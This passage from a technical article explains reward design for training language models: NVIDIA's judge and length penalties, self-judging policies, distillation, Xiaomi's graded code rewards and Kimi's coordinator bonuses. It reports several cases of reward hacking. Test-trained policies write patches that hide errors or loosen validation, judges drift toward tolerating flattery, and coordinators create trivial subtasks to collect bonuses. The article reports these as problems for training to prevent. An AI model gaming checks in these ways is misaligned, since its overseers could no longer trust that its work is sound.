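| A, B | 4 and 3 | 2 | 4 and 3 |
| B, C | 3 and 3 | 2 | 4.5 and 1.5 |
| C, D | 2 and 4 | 5 | 2 and 4 |
| D, A | 4 and 4 | 4 | 3.5 and 4.5 |

A's reward is $(4+4.5)/2=4.25$. B and D get 3.75 each, and C gets 1.75. Oddly, the tiebreak puts B 3 points ahead of C in their pair, although the two had tied, while A finishes only 1 point ahead of B in theirs. The ranking is 2 in both pairs. The circle also has no pair of A and C, so their rewards are comparable only if a 4 means the same in every pair.

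In October 2026, NVIDIA stopped comparing rollouts in a circle. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the judge now compares every rollout with the same response, written by Google's Gemma 4 31B, and the reward is the average of the scores on the separate rubrics. NVIDIA also penalised the judge for long reasoning, which made training substantially faster.

More comparisons can give a better signal, though. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, had Qwen3-1.7B judge its own chat responses, with eight rollouts per prompt. On the hard prompts of the ArenaHard benchmark, the untrained model won 6.4% of comparisons. After training, the win rate depended on what the judge saw at once:

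| What the judge saw | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Each rollout alone | 5.3% |
| Each rollout paired with one randomly chosen rollout | 6.3% |
| All 28 pairs | 8.5% |
| All 56 groups of three | 10.1% |

On creative writing and another benchmark, groups of three did no better than pairs. The uncertainty is about 0.8 points either way, so neighbouring rows are hard to tell apart. Still, comparing all pairs was clearly better than scoring each rollout alone.

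Nano's responses also grew quickly during this training. Most of the growth was in the reasoning, which the judge never saw, so longer answers weren't simply fooling it. NVIDIA added a length term for the reasoning and another for the answer:

$$0.5\left(1-\frac{\ell_i-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}}\right)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the length of the rollout's reasoning or answer, and the other two lengths are the shortest and longest in the group. The shortest gets 0.5 and the longest gets 0. NVIDIA also subtracts the group's average from this term, which makes no difference under GRPO. A rollout gets another 0.5 for having the shortest reasoning and another 0.5 for having the shortest answer, but only if its quality score is in the top fifth of the group. Length can therefore be worth 2 points, a lot on a scale from 1 to 5, but half of that is available only to responses with high quality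 scores. Responses became 30% shorter with no loss of accuracy. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses the judge, the scoring and the length terms for another NVIDIA model.

### Should a model judge its own work?

DeepSeek's arrangement takes less compute because there is no second large model to train or run alongside the policy. The judge also improves as the policy does. But the policy and the judge make the same mistakes. A model that has wrongly learned that a medicine is safe in pregnancy will recommend it and then approve the recommendation. The judge will catch the error if the rubric names the danger, but not if the rubric only requires accurate safety information. NVIDIA's judge only partly avoids this problem, because it and the policy start from the same fine-tuned model and probably share many errors.

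When a policy judges its own answers, its standards can also drift. An update that makes the policy more likely to flatter may also make it more tolerant of flattery as a judge, so the problem may not show up in the scores. A fixed judge applies the same standard throughout, but the policy gradually moves away from the kinds of answers that the judge learned from, which is how overoptimisation begins.

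Aggarwal and colleagues tested several of these points on mathematics. They trained a policy, Qwen3-1.7B, on 3,000 problems whose answers, such as equations, are hard for a program to compare, and they gave the judge no reference answers. To train each judge, they had GPT-OSS-120B mark solutions right or wrong and rewarded the judge for giving the same verdict. They trained one judge on the policy's own solutions and two others on solutions by other models. The table gives the policy's average accuracy on five mathematics competitions after training with each judge.

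| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 35.2% |
| Best of three scalar reward models (7 to 8 billion parameters) | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, prompted | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on the policy's solutions | 37.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prompted | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on solutions by Llama-3.1-8B | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on solutions by Qwen3-8B | 40.4% |
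| Qwen3-32B, trained on the policy's solutions | 43.4% |

All three trained versions of Qwen3-32B became more accurate at judging solutions like those they were trained on, but only the one trained on the policy's own solutions worked better than the untrained judge when used to train the policy. The competitions have only about 30 problems each, so gaps of one or two points aren't strong evidence. The result still favours continuing to train the judge on the current policy's solutions. This is easy for DeepSeek, which trains the judge and the policy together. NVIDIA keeps the same judge from round to round and so gives up this advantage.

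The results for the small judge are less encouraging for DeepSeek. When the policy judged itself, its accuracy rose by 3.6 points, more than with any of the scalar reward models. But training it to judge barely improved the accuracy of its verdicts, while that of Qwen3-32B's verdicts improved by 10 points. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that a judge needs to be considerably more capable than the policy. If this also holds for the largest models, it is a problem for both companies, since NVIDIA's judge is no larger than its policy.

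There are good reasons to doubt that it is, however. V4-Pro is more than 900 times as large as Qwen3-1.7B, which may be too weak to judge competition mathematics. DeepSeek's judge also has a rubric, and checking a response against one is often easier than finding an error unaided. Qwen3-1.7B did judge its own chat responses well enough to raise its length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark from 37.5% to 43.9%, compared with 43.0% for the better of two scalar reward models. But a rubric doesn't guarantee success, since Qwen3 8B failed to improve a copy of itself on HealthBench even with one. In all these experiments, the judge's weights stayed fixed while the policy trained, so they don't test the riskiest part of DeepSeek's design, which is that both change together.

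### Distilling the specialists into one model

NVIDIA changed its view of specialists within six months. In December 2025, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reported that training on all tasks at once was more stable and less prone to reward hacking than training in stages, which often damaged some skills. NVIDIA kept the joint run for Ultra, but found that as the number of tasks grew, each domain contributed fewer examples to a batch, which weakened its training signal and made the domains harder to balance. DeepSeek replaced joint reinforcement learning with distillation. It says that joint training and averaging the specialists' weights both often reduce performance.

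Using specialist teachers also avoids adding up unlike rewards. Each teacher trains on its own reward, so a chat score from 1 to 5 and a pass-or-fail test never have to share a scale.

In on-policy distillation, the policy in training is the student and writes the rollouts. A teacher reads each rollout and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. DeepSeek's loss for $N$ teachers $\pi_{E_1},\dots,\pi_{E_N}$ is

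$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $w_i$ is the weight of teacher $i$. In practice the student learns from the teacher that fits the task, so the mathematics teacher handles mathematics problems.

This loss contains a reward for every token. Take one position in a rollout, with $s$ as the prompt and the text so far, and write out the divergence over the possible next tokens $v$:

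$$-\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_E\big)=\sum_v\pi_\theta(v\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_E(v\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(v\mid s)}$$

The right-hand side is the average of the log-probability ratio over the tokens the student might write. Minimising the divergence therefore means maximising the average of this ratio, just as reinforcement learning maximises an average reward. The gradient confirms it:

$$-\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}=\sum_v\pi_\theta(v\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_E(v\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(v\mid s)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(v\mid s)\;-\;\sum_v\pi_\theta(v\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(v\mid s)$$

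The last sum is zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update. What remains is the policy gradient with the log ratio as the advantage:

$$A_t=\log\pi_E(y_t\mid s_t)-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$$

Suppose only two tokens are possible. The student gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while the teacher gives them 0.4 and 0.6. If the student writes the first token, the advantage is $\log 0.5=-0.69$, and training makes that token less likely. If the student writes the second, the advantage is $\log 3=+1.10$. Once the student matches the teacher, both advantages are zero.

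The signal is much denser than an outcome reward. A 2,000-token solution gets 2,000 separate advantages, and the student can still learn from a prompt on which every attempt fails. The method doesn't need a group of rollouts for each prompt, and NVIDIA found no benefit from using more than one. But each advantage reflects only how the teacher scores that token, not whether the token leads to a good answer later.

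The two companies calculate the loss differently. NVIDIA scores only the tokens that the student wrote and puts their advantages into PPO's clipped objective. In the example, the advantage is −0.69 in 80% of cases and +1.10 in 20%. DeepSeek found that such estimates vary too much and often make training unstable, so it compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for the entire vocabulary, which gives the exact divergence of 0.33 every time. NVIDIA also tried this, but it didn't help and did consistently worse on some agent tasks. NVIDIA suspects that a teacher's full set of probabilities is unreliable when the student's text is unlike anything the teacher would write. Neither company has published a test that would settle the question.

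### What the student learned

Many of NVIDIA's teacher models had been trained on different examples than the student, so the student's rollouts differed from the teachers' training data and the teachers' scores were less useful. The warm-up before distillation fixes much of this by briefly fine-tuning the student on data like the teachers'. With the warm-up, the student's score rose from 35.3 to 46.7 on GDPval, a benchmark of office work, and from 33.0 to 44.4 on BrowseComp, which tests web research.

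The table compares the student before and after both rounds of distillation with the specialist teacher for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Before | After | Teacher | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0, command-line tasks | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 173% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, repairing software | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 88% |
| GDPval, office work | 28.9 | 46.7 | 49.5 | 86% |
| OmniScience, avoiding invented answers | 46.3 | 78.7 | 87.0 | 80% |
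| BrowseComp, web research | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 67% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 17% |

The student scored higher than its teacher on Terminal Bench, with its largest lead on data science, possibly because it had also learned from the office-work teacher. It gained least on Humanity's Last Exam, where the teacher's advantage came partly from extra fine-tuning on solutions written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A teacher can only score what the student writes, so distillation works best when the student already takes good actions sometimes and needs to take them more often. The warm-up made almost no difference on Humanity's Last Exam.

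### Reward models move upstream

The final stage of both pipelines uses no reward model, but the teachers' probabilities carry the influence of the rewards that trained them. Suppose that a teacher has reached the exact optimum of the standard objective, $\pi^*=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{R/\beta}$. The student's divergence from it is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\log Z(x)\big]$$

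Multiplying by $-\beta$ and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log Z(x)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

The left-hand side is the objective the teacher trained on. Only the last term on the right depends on the student, so imitating such a teacher has the same goal as training directly on its reward model. The equation is an idealisation, because real teachers do not reach the optimum and many train without a KL penalty. But it explains how a student can learn behaviour that a reward model scores highly without receiving a score from it.

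Distillation has therefore moved reward models to earlier stages of training more than it has replaced them. At NVIDIA, a reward model selects chat answers for the first fine-tuning stage, and the new reward model trains a chat teacher in each of the two rounds. At DeepSeek, the judge is part of the policy that becomes a specialist. Some teachers, however, are trained without rewards. NVIDIA trained its search teacher only by imitation, on examples of web research that included how to discard old results when the text grew too long.

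The student can also inherit a teacher's flaws. If the chat teacher has learned to exploit its judge, the student lowers its distillation loss by imitating that behavior. NVIDIA's comparison of students and teachers includes tests of instruction following but none of general chat quality, so it doesn't show how much of the judge's influence, good or bad, reaches the final model.

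## Rewarding code beyond passing the tests: MiMo-V2.6

DeepSeek and NVIDIA use language models as judges mainly where a program can't check the answer. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, also uses one to judge code that tests can check, because code that passes its tests may still be hard to maintain. Its MiMo-V2.6 models came out in September 2026, and programming made up 68% of their reinforcement learning tasks. The larger model, Pro, has 1.02 trillion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. The smaller one, Flash, has 310 billion and uses 15 billion.

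### Tests as the reward

Xiaomi's technical report, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), describes tasks that give the policy a code repository and a description of a bug or a missing feature. The policy reads files, edits them and runs commands, sometimes for more than 100 turns. Programmers call the resulting set of changes a patch. Two kinds of test decide whether it succeeds:

- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and have to pass once the patch is in place. They check that the patch solves the problem.
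- Pass-to-pass tests already pass on the original code and have to keep passing. They check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

The patch earns 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* sets out the same rule for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of problems from open-source projects.

Xiaomi takes many tasks from GitHub, where the original developers' patch can serve as a reference. Others come from employees' requests, detailed specifications or features of existing programs. If a task has a reference patch, Xiaomi runs the tests before and after applying it, and requires the right results in eight reruns. This removes many flaky tests, which give different results when nothing has changed. A test that fails at random 30% of the time has only a 6% chance of passing all eight runs ($0.7^8$), but one that fails 10% of the time has a 43% chance,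 so some mildly flaky tests probably remain.

A test can also give the same wrong result every time. To find such errors, Xiaomi has a coding agent attempt each task four times. A second agent then works out what a correct solution requires, judges the four patches, and compares its verdicts with the test results. The tests may miss something if they pass a patch that the agent judges wrong, or be too strict if they fail one it judges correct. Xiaomi reviews the task further in either case.

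Overly strict tests are common in tasks taken from open-source projects. For *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI audited 27.6% of that benchmark's problems, chosen from those that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* attributes this to developers writing such tests to validate one particular change, not to accept every valid solution.

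### What a passing patch can hide

Even accurate tests measure only part of what developers care about. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Their reasons included poor code quality and damage to other code. The maintainers also approved only 68% of 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, so METR uses that rate as the baseline for the AI patches.

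Under GRPO, a pass/fail reward gives every passing rollout in a group the same advantage. Suppose one patch corrects a faulty calculation, and another catches the resulting error and ignores it. If both pass, training reinforces them equally. It may come to favour the second approach if hiding errors is an easier way to pass. Xiaomi's audits of policies trained on tests alone found more and more patches that hid errors, loosened validation, exposed internal functions unnecessarily or added code for compatibility problems that might not exist.

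### Multiplying the test result by quality

For some tasks that the policy usually solves, Xiaomi prepares criteria in advance. An agent studies the task, the repository and several earlier attempts, then writes two rubrics. The solution rubric covers the finished code, such as whether it handles unusual inputs, and the behaviour rubric covers how the policy worked, such as whether it checked the effects of its changes. The criteria have to follow from the task, so that an incidental choice in one successful attempt doesn't become a requirement.

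During training, a grading agent enters each rollout's environment, inspects the code and the record of the work, and gives a score for each rubric. The reward is

$$R=R_{\text{test}}\cdot S_{\text{sol}}\cdot S_{\text{beh}}$$

A passing patch with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 earns 0.72. A failing patch earns 0 however elegant it is, so the tests act as a gate, much like the safety judge in Microsoft's reward. The scores also provide a training signal when every rollout passes, which a pass/fail reward can't do.

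The product can change which policy earns the highest average reward. Suppose a quick fix passes 90% of the time and its two scores multiply to 0.6, while a thorough fix passes 70% of the time and its scores multiply to 0.9. Their average rewards are 0.54 and 0.63, so training favours the thorough fix even though it fails more often. This matters less on tasks that the policy solves nearly every time with either approach, which may be one reason Xiaomi uses the method only on easier tasks. Xiaomi reports no results for this method on its own.

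### Comparing all the attempts at once

For the remaining programming tasks, an agent compares the rollouts in a group with one another. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, describe this method in detail. The grader is a version of MiMo-V2.6-Pro from before reinforcement learning. It works in a shared workspace that contains the repository and every rollout's patch, test results and full record, and proceeds like this:

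1. It reads a turn-by-turn summary of the rollouts and decides which parts need a closer look.
2. It checks the patches against the code and the test logs, and runs further tests if reading doesn't settle a question.
3. It scores each passing patch from 1 to 5 on five criteria: whether the approach suits the problem (30% of the total), how precisely the patch carries it out (25%), whether it changes only what is necessary (20%), whether it avoids side effects (15%) and whether it fits the style of the existing code (10%).
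4. It ranks the passing patches and can leave ties.

Failed attempts get no rank, but they show the grader which requirements are easy to miss. Resemblance to the reference patch doesn't count as a merit. (The grader also sets the reward to zero if a rollout copied a leaked solution, one of Xiaomi's defences against reward hacking.)

Each passing patch then gets a quality factor $f_i$ of at most 1, which determines its share of the credit. Take four rollouts, two of which pass. Xiaomi subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the passes have advantages of 0.5 and the failures −0.5. Let the quality factors of the passes be 1 and 0.5. Multiplying by these factors gives 0.5 and 0.25, which add up to 0.75, although the passes had a total of 1 before. The method therefore scales both up by

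$$\lambda=\frac{\sum_{j\in P}A_j}{\sum_{j\in P}f_jA_j}=\frac{0.5+0.5}{0.5+0.25}=1.333$$

where $P$ is the set of passing rollouts. Their new advantages are $\lambda f_iA_i$, or 0.667 and 0.333, and the failures keep −0.5. The table compares this with two simpler ways of using the same factors:

| Rollout | Tests only | Factors without rescaling | Factors applied to the reward | Redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
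| Passes, factor 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.625 | +0.667 |
| Passes, factor 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.25 | +0.125 | +0.333 |
| Fails | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.375 | −0.5 |
| Fails | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.375 | −0.5 |
| Sum | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Without rescaling, the negative advantages outweigh the positive ones. Applying the factors to the reward before subtracting the mean avoids this, but it weakens the penalty for failing and gives the better patch five times the other's advantage instead of twice. It can also discourage a working solution. If 14 of 16 rollouts pass with a factor of 1, one passes with a factor of 0.4 and one fails, the mean reward is 0.9 and the weaker pass gets an advantage of −0.5. Under redistribution, its advantage is about +0.03.

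For pass/fail rewards, the new advantage of a passing rollout simplifies to

$$A_i'=(1-\bar R)\,\frac{f_i}{\bar f}$$

where $\bar R$ is the share of rollouts that pass and $\bar f$ is the average factor among them. Quality therefore has less influence as the policy gets better at a task. When 15 of 16 rollouts pass, they have only 0.0625 each to redistribute, and Xiaomi drops groups where all of them pass. This is the case that the prepared rubrics can handle.

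In practice the shifts are often milder than in the example. The best strong patch gets a factor of 1, and other strong ones get 0.9. Middling patches get from 0.85 down to 0.4, depending on their rank. A patch with a major defect, such as a rewrite nobody asked for, gets 0.2. If a group of four has two passing patches, one strong and one middling, their factors are 1 and 0.85, and their advantages become 0.54 and 0.46.

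Xiaomi also limits the scaling factor to 1.5 for Flash and then subtracts the mean again. This matters most when a bad patch is the only one that passes. Without the limit, the scaling would cancel the patch's factor of 0.2 and restore its full advantage, which is 0.75 in a group of four. With the limit, the patch gets an advantage of 0.36 and the three failures get −0.12 each. The policy still learns to pass the tests, but it learns less strongly from the bad patch.

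### Results with and without the group grader

Dong and colleagues trained Flash on programming tasks alone, once with only the tests as the reward and once with group grading. In a third run, they lowered the advantages of weaker patches but left out the rescaling. The table shows the results after 28 steps on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software engineering tasks:

| | Tests only | Factors without rescaling | Redistribution |
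|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 50.2% | 56.2% | 62.2% |
| Turns per attempt | 132 | 144 | 112 |
| Tokens per attempt | 192,000 | 236,000 | 173,000 |

The gap of 12 points partly reflects a collapse in the run that used only tests. That run had reached 58.5% at step 20, but Xiaomi stopped it at step 28 because it was getting worse so quickly. Its attempts had grown longer, and more of them hit the length limit. The graded run's lead is about 4 points when measured against the tests-only run's score at step 20. The graded run later peaked at 63.4% at step 44. On SWE-bench Pro, where tasks are shorter, the tests-only run stayed at about 59% from step 16, while the graded run reached 62.5% at step 52. Group grading also used 6.5% fewer turns and 14% fewer tokens on that benchmark at step 28.

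This experiment may exaggerate how badly training goes without the grader. Xiaomi averaged the loss over all tokens, which gives prompts with long rollouts more influence. In its full-scale runs, it averaged within each prompt first to keep rollout length from growing too fast. Part of the benefit may also come from the grader's rejection of leaked solutions rather than its ranking.

The run without rescaling supports the argument about balance. A negative advantage takes probability away from the tokens the policy wrote and spreads it over the alternatives, so too many negative advantages make the output more random. Over 30 steps, the policy's entropy, a measure of this randomness, rose from 0.36 to 0.91 without rescaling and to 0.51 with it. The average training rollout grew from 47,000 to 114,000 tokens without rescaling and to 70,000 with it.

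Xiaomi's audits found that the policy trained with the grader also wrote smaller, more precise patches that stayed within the task and were easier to maintain. In a blind comparison on 30 DeepSWE tasks, Claude Opus 5 gave the graded policy's attempts an average of 4.03 out of 5 and the other policy's 3.70. It also ranked an attempt by the graded policy first in 65% of the groups. But Opus used the same five criteria as the training grader, and Xiaomi had used Opus as the grader in an early version. The comparison therefore shows that the policy learned what the grader rewards. A review by maintainers, as in METR's experiment, would be a better test of whether developers would accept more of its patches.

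### What the full runs can and can't show

In the full-scale runs, Pro's score on DeepSWE rose from 58.4% to 72.6% and Flash's from 48.7% to 65.7%. Each run had 30 steps, with 1,568 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt, for a total of about 750,000 rollouts. According to TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026), this took less than six days.

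The gains of 14 and 17 points can't be attributed to the grader alone, because Xiaomi ran no full-scale training without it. The policies also learned from test results, rubric scores on easier tasks, penalties for length and faulty tool calls, and tasks outside programming. The batches were about 12 times as large as in the smaller experiment. Xiaomi also varied the harness, the software that gives the model its tools, and froze the part of the network that selects which parameters each token uses, because training it had unbalanced the model.

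The smaller experiment gives a rough estimate of how much the tests contribute. Flash probably began it near 48.7% too, since both experiments started from the same kind of checkpoint. With only tests as the reward, Flash gained about 10 points before it declined. Tests alone may therefore account for more than half of Flash's improvement, and the grader may help that improvement last longer.

Much of the progress over the previous model came before this stage. MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 19.0% on DeepSWE, and the new Pro already scored 58.4% when reinforcement learning began, after further training on examples of agents at work. (After reinforcement learning, Xiaomi distilled several teachers into each model, and the final scores were 71.9% for Pro and 67.9% for Flash.)

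### Penalties for length and faulty steps

Token use still rose during the full runs, although the reward contained a penalty for length. Xiaomi applies the penalty only to successful rollouts, and only if the group's pass rate is above a threshold, so that the policy stays free to explore on hard tasks. The reference length $\ell^*$ is a chosen percentile of the lengths of the group's successful rollouts. A successful rollout of length $\ell_i$ gets the reward

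$$\tilde R_i=R_i-X\left[\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\ell_i/\ell^*-1-\delta}{s-\delta},\,0,\,1\right)\right]^{\gamma}$$

Here $X$ is the largest possible deduction, $\delta$ is the relative excess allowed without a deduction, $s$ is the excess at which the deduction reaches its maximum, and $\gamma$ controls how gradually the deduction starts.

Suppose that three of four rollouts pass, with lengths of 80,000, 100,000 and 160,000 tokens. The reference is their median, 100,000. Xiaomi doesn't give its settings, so let $X=0.2$, $\delta=0.1$, $s=1.1$ and $\gamma=1$. The longest rollout is 60% longer than the reference, so the fraction is $(0.6-0.1)/1.0=0.5$ and the deduction is 0.1. The rewards are 1, 1, 0.9 and 0, with a mean of 0.725. The two shorter passes get advantages of +0.275, the long one gets +0.175 and the failure gets −0.725. Without the penalty, each pass would get +0.25. The group grader's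 factors then apply to these advantages.

Under Xiaomi's penalty, a policy whose correct solutions are all about equally long earns the full reward, even if they are all long. A penalty on every token would instead always favor the shortest correct solution. In practice, rollouts vary in length, and training discourages the longest ones in each group. As these become rarer, the reference length falls and solutions that used to be acceptable can become too long, so training keeps pushing toward shorter solutions without a fixed target.

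The penalty can also make the policy trade some accuracy for brevity. Suppose an extra round of checking raises the pass rate from 80% to 85% but lengthens rollouts enough to lower the reward for a success from 1 to 0.9. The average reward is then $0.85\times0.9=0.765$ with the check and 0.80 without it, so training discourages the check. A long success still earns more than a failure as long as $X$ is below 1.

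Xiaomi's other penalty applies to single steps. A rollout can succeed even though the policy called a nonexistent tool or garbled the arguments of a real one, and ordinary GRPO then reinforces those mistakes along with the rest of the rollout. Xiaomi flags the tokens in such steps. It sets their advantages to zero if the rollout's advantage is positive, and multiplies them by a number $\kappa$ greater than 1 if it is negative. It then adjusts the advantages of the unflagged tokens across the batch so that the positive and negative totals each stay unchanged, within set limits.

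For example, suppose a rollout has 1,000 tokens, 50 of them in a faulty tool call, and no other rollout in the batch has an advantage of the same sign. If the rollout's advantage is +0.5, each token in the faulty call gets 0 and every other token gets 0.526. If the advantage is −0.5 and $\kappa$ is 2, each token in the faulty call gets −1 and every other token gets −0.474.

The reward for the rollout as a whole doesn't change, but the behaviour that training favours does. With pass/fail rewards alone, a policy that always passes is optimal even if it makes faulty calls. The penalty gives those calls no credit in successful rollouts and extra blame in failed ones, so the policy learns to avoid them. Keeping the totals constant preserves the balance between encouragement and discouragement, but the shaping still isn't neutral, since the policy learns to avoid even a useful faulty call, perhaps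 one whose error message lists the available tools.

### Predicting the test results: SWE-Critix

All of Xiaomi's programming rewards depend on tests, but many real tasks have none. Hu and Chong (2026), in *SWE-CRITIX*, trained a judge to predict from the record of an attempt whether the patch would pass the tests. They first fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on 10,390 attempts with explanations by GPT-5.5, which had compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem. They then trained it with GRPO on roughly ten times as many attempts, without explanations. The judge writes an analysis and ends with yes or no. Its reward is +1 if this verdict matches the test results and −1 otherwise.

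The researchers tested the judge on 43,445 attempts at problems it hadn't seen:

| Judge | Accuracy | Successful attempts accepted | Failed attempts accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57% | 85% | 85% | 0 |
| After fine-tuning | 66% | 67% | 38% | 0.30 |
| After reinforcement learning | 78% | 85% | 36% | 0.49 |

About 66% of the attempts were successful, so a judge that accepted every attempt would match the accuracy of the fine-tuned judge. The last column is more informative because it shows $1-a-b$, the factor that determines how much a policy can learn from a checker with random errors. By this measure, the untrained judge was useless as a reward, fine-tuning made it somewhat useful, and reinforcement learning improved it considerably. After reinforcement learning, the factor was about the same as that of the language model that checked MATH-500 answers.

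The judge still accepts more than a third of failed attempts, and a policy could learn to produce the kinds of failure the judge misses. It did worst on problems from R2E-Gym, one of its three sources, where it was right 62% of the time and accepting every attempt would have been right 68% of the time. The test results it learned from can also be wrong, and its reward doesn't check whether its written analysis is sound.

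Hu and Chong leave its use as a training reward to future work. It learned only from attempts by one model in one harness, so it might do worse on attempts by a different policy. It would also need to handle longer records, since Hu and Chong excluded attempts of more than 64,000 tokens, while the rollouts in MiMo-V2.6's full runs averaged 110,000 to 150,000.

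## Shaping rewards for agents: Kimi K2.5 and K2-Horizon

An agent that works for hours may take hundreds of actions, and a single reward at the end doesn't show which of them mattered. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem.

Suppose a shop's agent has to refund a customer for a broken lamp, and makes two attempts:

| Step | Attempt A | Attempt B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the customer | Looks up the customer |
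| 2 | Calls a tool that doesn't exist | Reads the refund policy |
| 3 | Finds the order for the lamp | Opens an order for a chair |
| 4 | Refunds the lamp | Refunds the chair |
| Reward | 1 | 0 |

GRPO gives every token the agent wrote in attempt A an advantage of +1, including the call to the nonexistent tool. Every token it wrote in attempt B gets −1, including the sensible decision to read the policy. These errors cancel out slowly, over many attempts. If a good step raises the success rate from 50% to 55%, it takes about 800 attempts with the step and 800 without it before the difference in success rates reaches two standard errors. Developers therefore add rewards for useful behaviour along the way, or score some steps separately.

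### A coordinator and its sub-agents

Credit is even harder to assign when several agents share a task. In Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI released in January 2026, a coordinator can split a task into subtasks and create sub-agents that work on them in parallel. A sub-agent can do its part well or badly whether or not the final answer is correct. Moonshot avoids this problem by training only the coordinator. The sub-agents run on frozen earlier versions of the model, and the coordinator treats their reports like the output of any other tool.

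*Kimi K2.5* (2026) gives the coordinator's reward as

$$r=\lambda_1\,r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2\,r_{\text{finish}}+r_{\text{perf}}$$

Here $r_{\text{perf}}$ scores the final result, $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards creating sub-agents, and $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards the share of subtasks that the sub-agents complete. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ start above zero and decrease to zero during training.

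Without the first bonus, the coordinator tends to do everything itself, a failure that Moonshot calls serial collapse. Early in training, the coordinator probably delegates badly, so delegating earns less reward than working alone, and it stops delegating before it learns to do so well. The bonus encourages delegation, but the coordinator can also earn it by creating many sub-agents without dividing the task sensibly. Moonshot calls this spurious parallelism and added $r_{\text{finish}}$ to prevent it. The coordinator can exploit that term in turn by assigning subtasks so trivial that a sub-agent always completes them.

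The next table illustrates this with invented scores and both weights at 0.3:

| Coordinator's behaviour | $r_{\text{parallel}}$ | $r_{\text{finish}}$ | $r_{\text{perf}}$ | With the first bonus | With both bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sets five useful subtasks | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Sets ten vague subtasks | 1 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
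| Sets ten trivial subtasks | 1 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.95 |

With only the task score, working alone earns the highest reward. Adding the first bonus makes useful delegation score higher than working alone, but delegating vague or trivial subtasks scores higher still. Adding the second bonus drops vague subtasks below useful ones, but trivial subtasks still score highest.

Like a length penalty, neither bonus is potential-based, so the shaping theorem doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Moonshot addresses this by fading the bonus weights to zero, after which training maximises $r_{\text{perf}}$ alone. If the coordinator has by then learned to delegate well enough to beat working alone, the reward will still favour delegation. But a coordinator that has learned to create trivial subtasks may take a long time to unlearn this, even after the objective is restored.

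Fading the bonuses also works better because Moonshot subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. In Wang's experiments, that division kept small bonuses at full strength.

Moonshot limits the coordinator's running time by counting what it calls critical steps:

$$\text{critical steps}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}}+\max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\Big)$$

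In each stage $t$, $S_{\text{main}}$ is the number of steps the coordinator takes and $S_{\text{sub},i}$ is the number sub-agent $i$ takes. If the coordinator takes one step to start three sub-agents, which need 12, 15 and 40 steps, the stage counts as 41 steps even though the agents took 68 in total. Splitting the longest subtask into two halves of 20 steps reduces the count to 21. Adding ten short subtasks does not change the count, so the limit encourages a balanced division but does not penalize wasted work. Moonshot also trained on prompts that a single agent could hardly finish within its limits, such as searches across many independent sources. These prompts never told the model to work in parallel.

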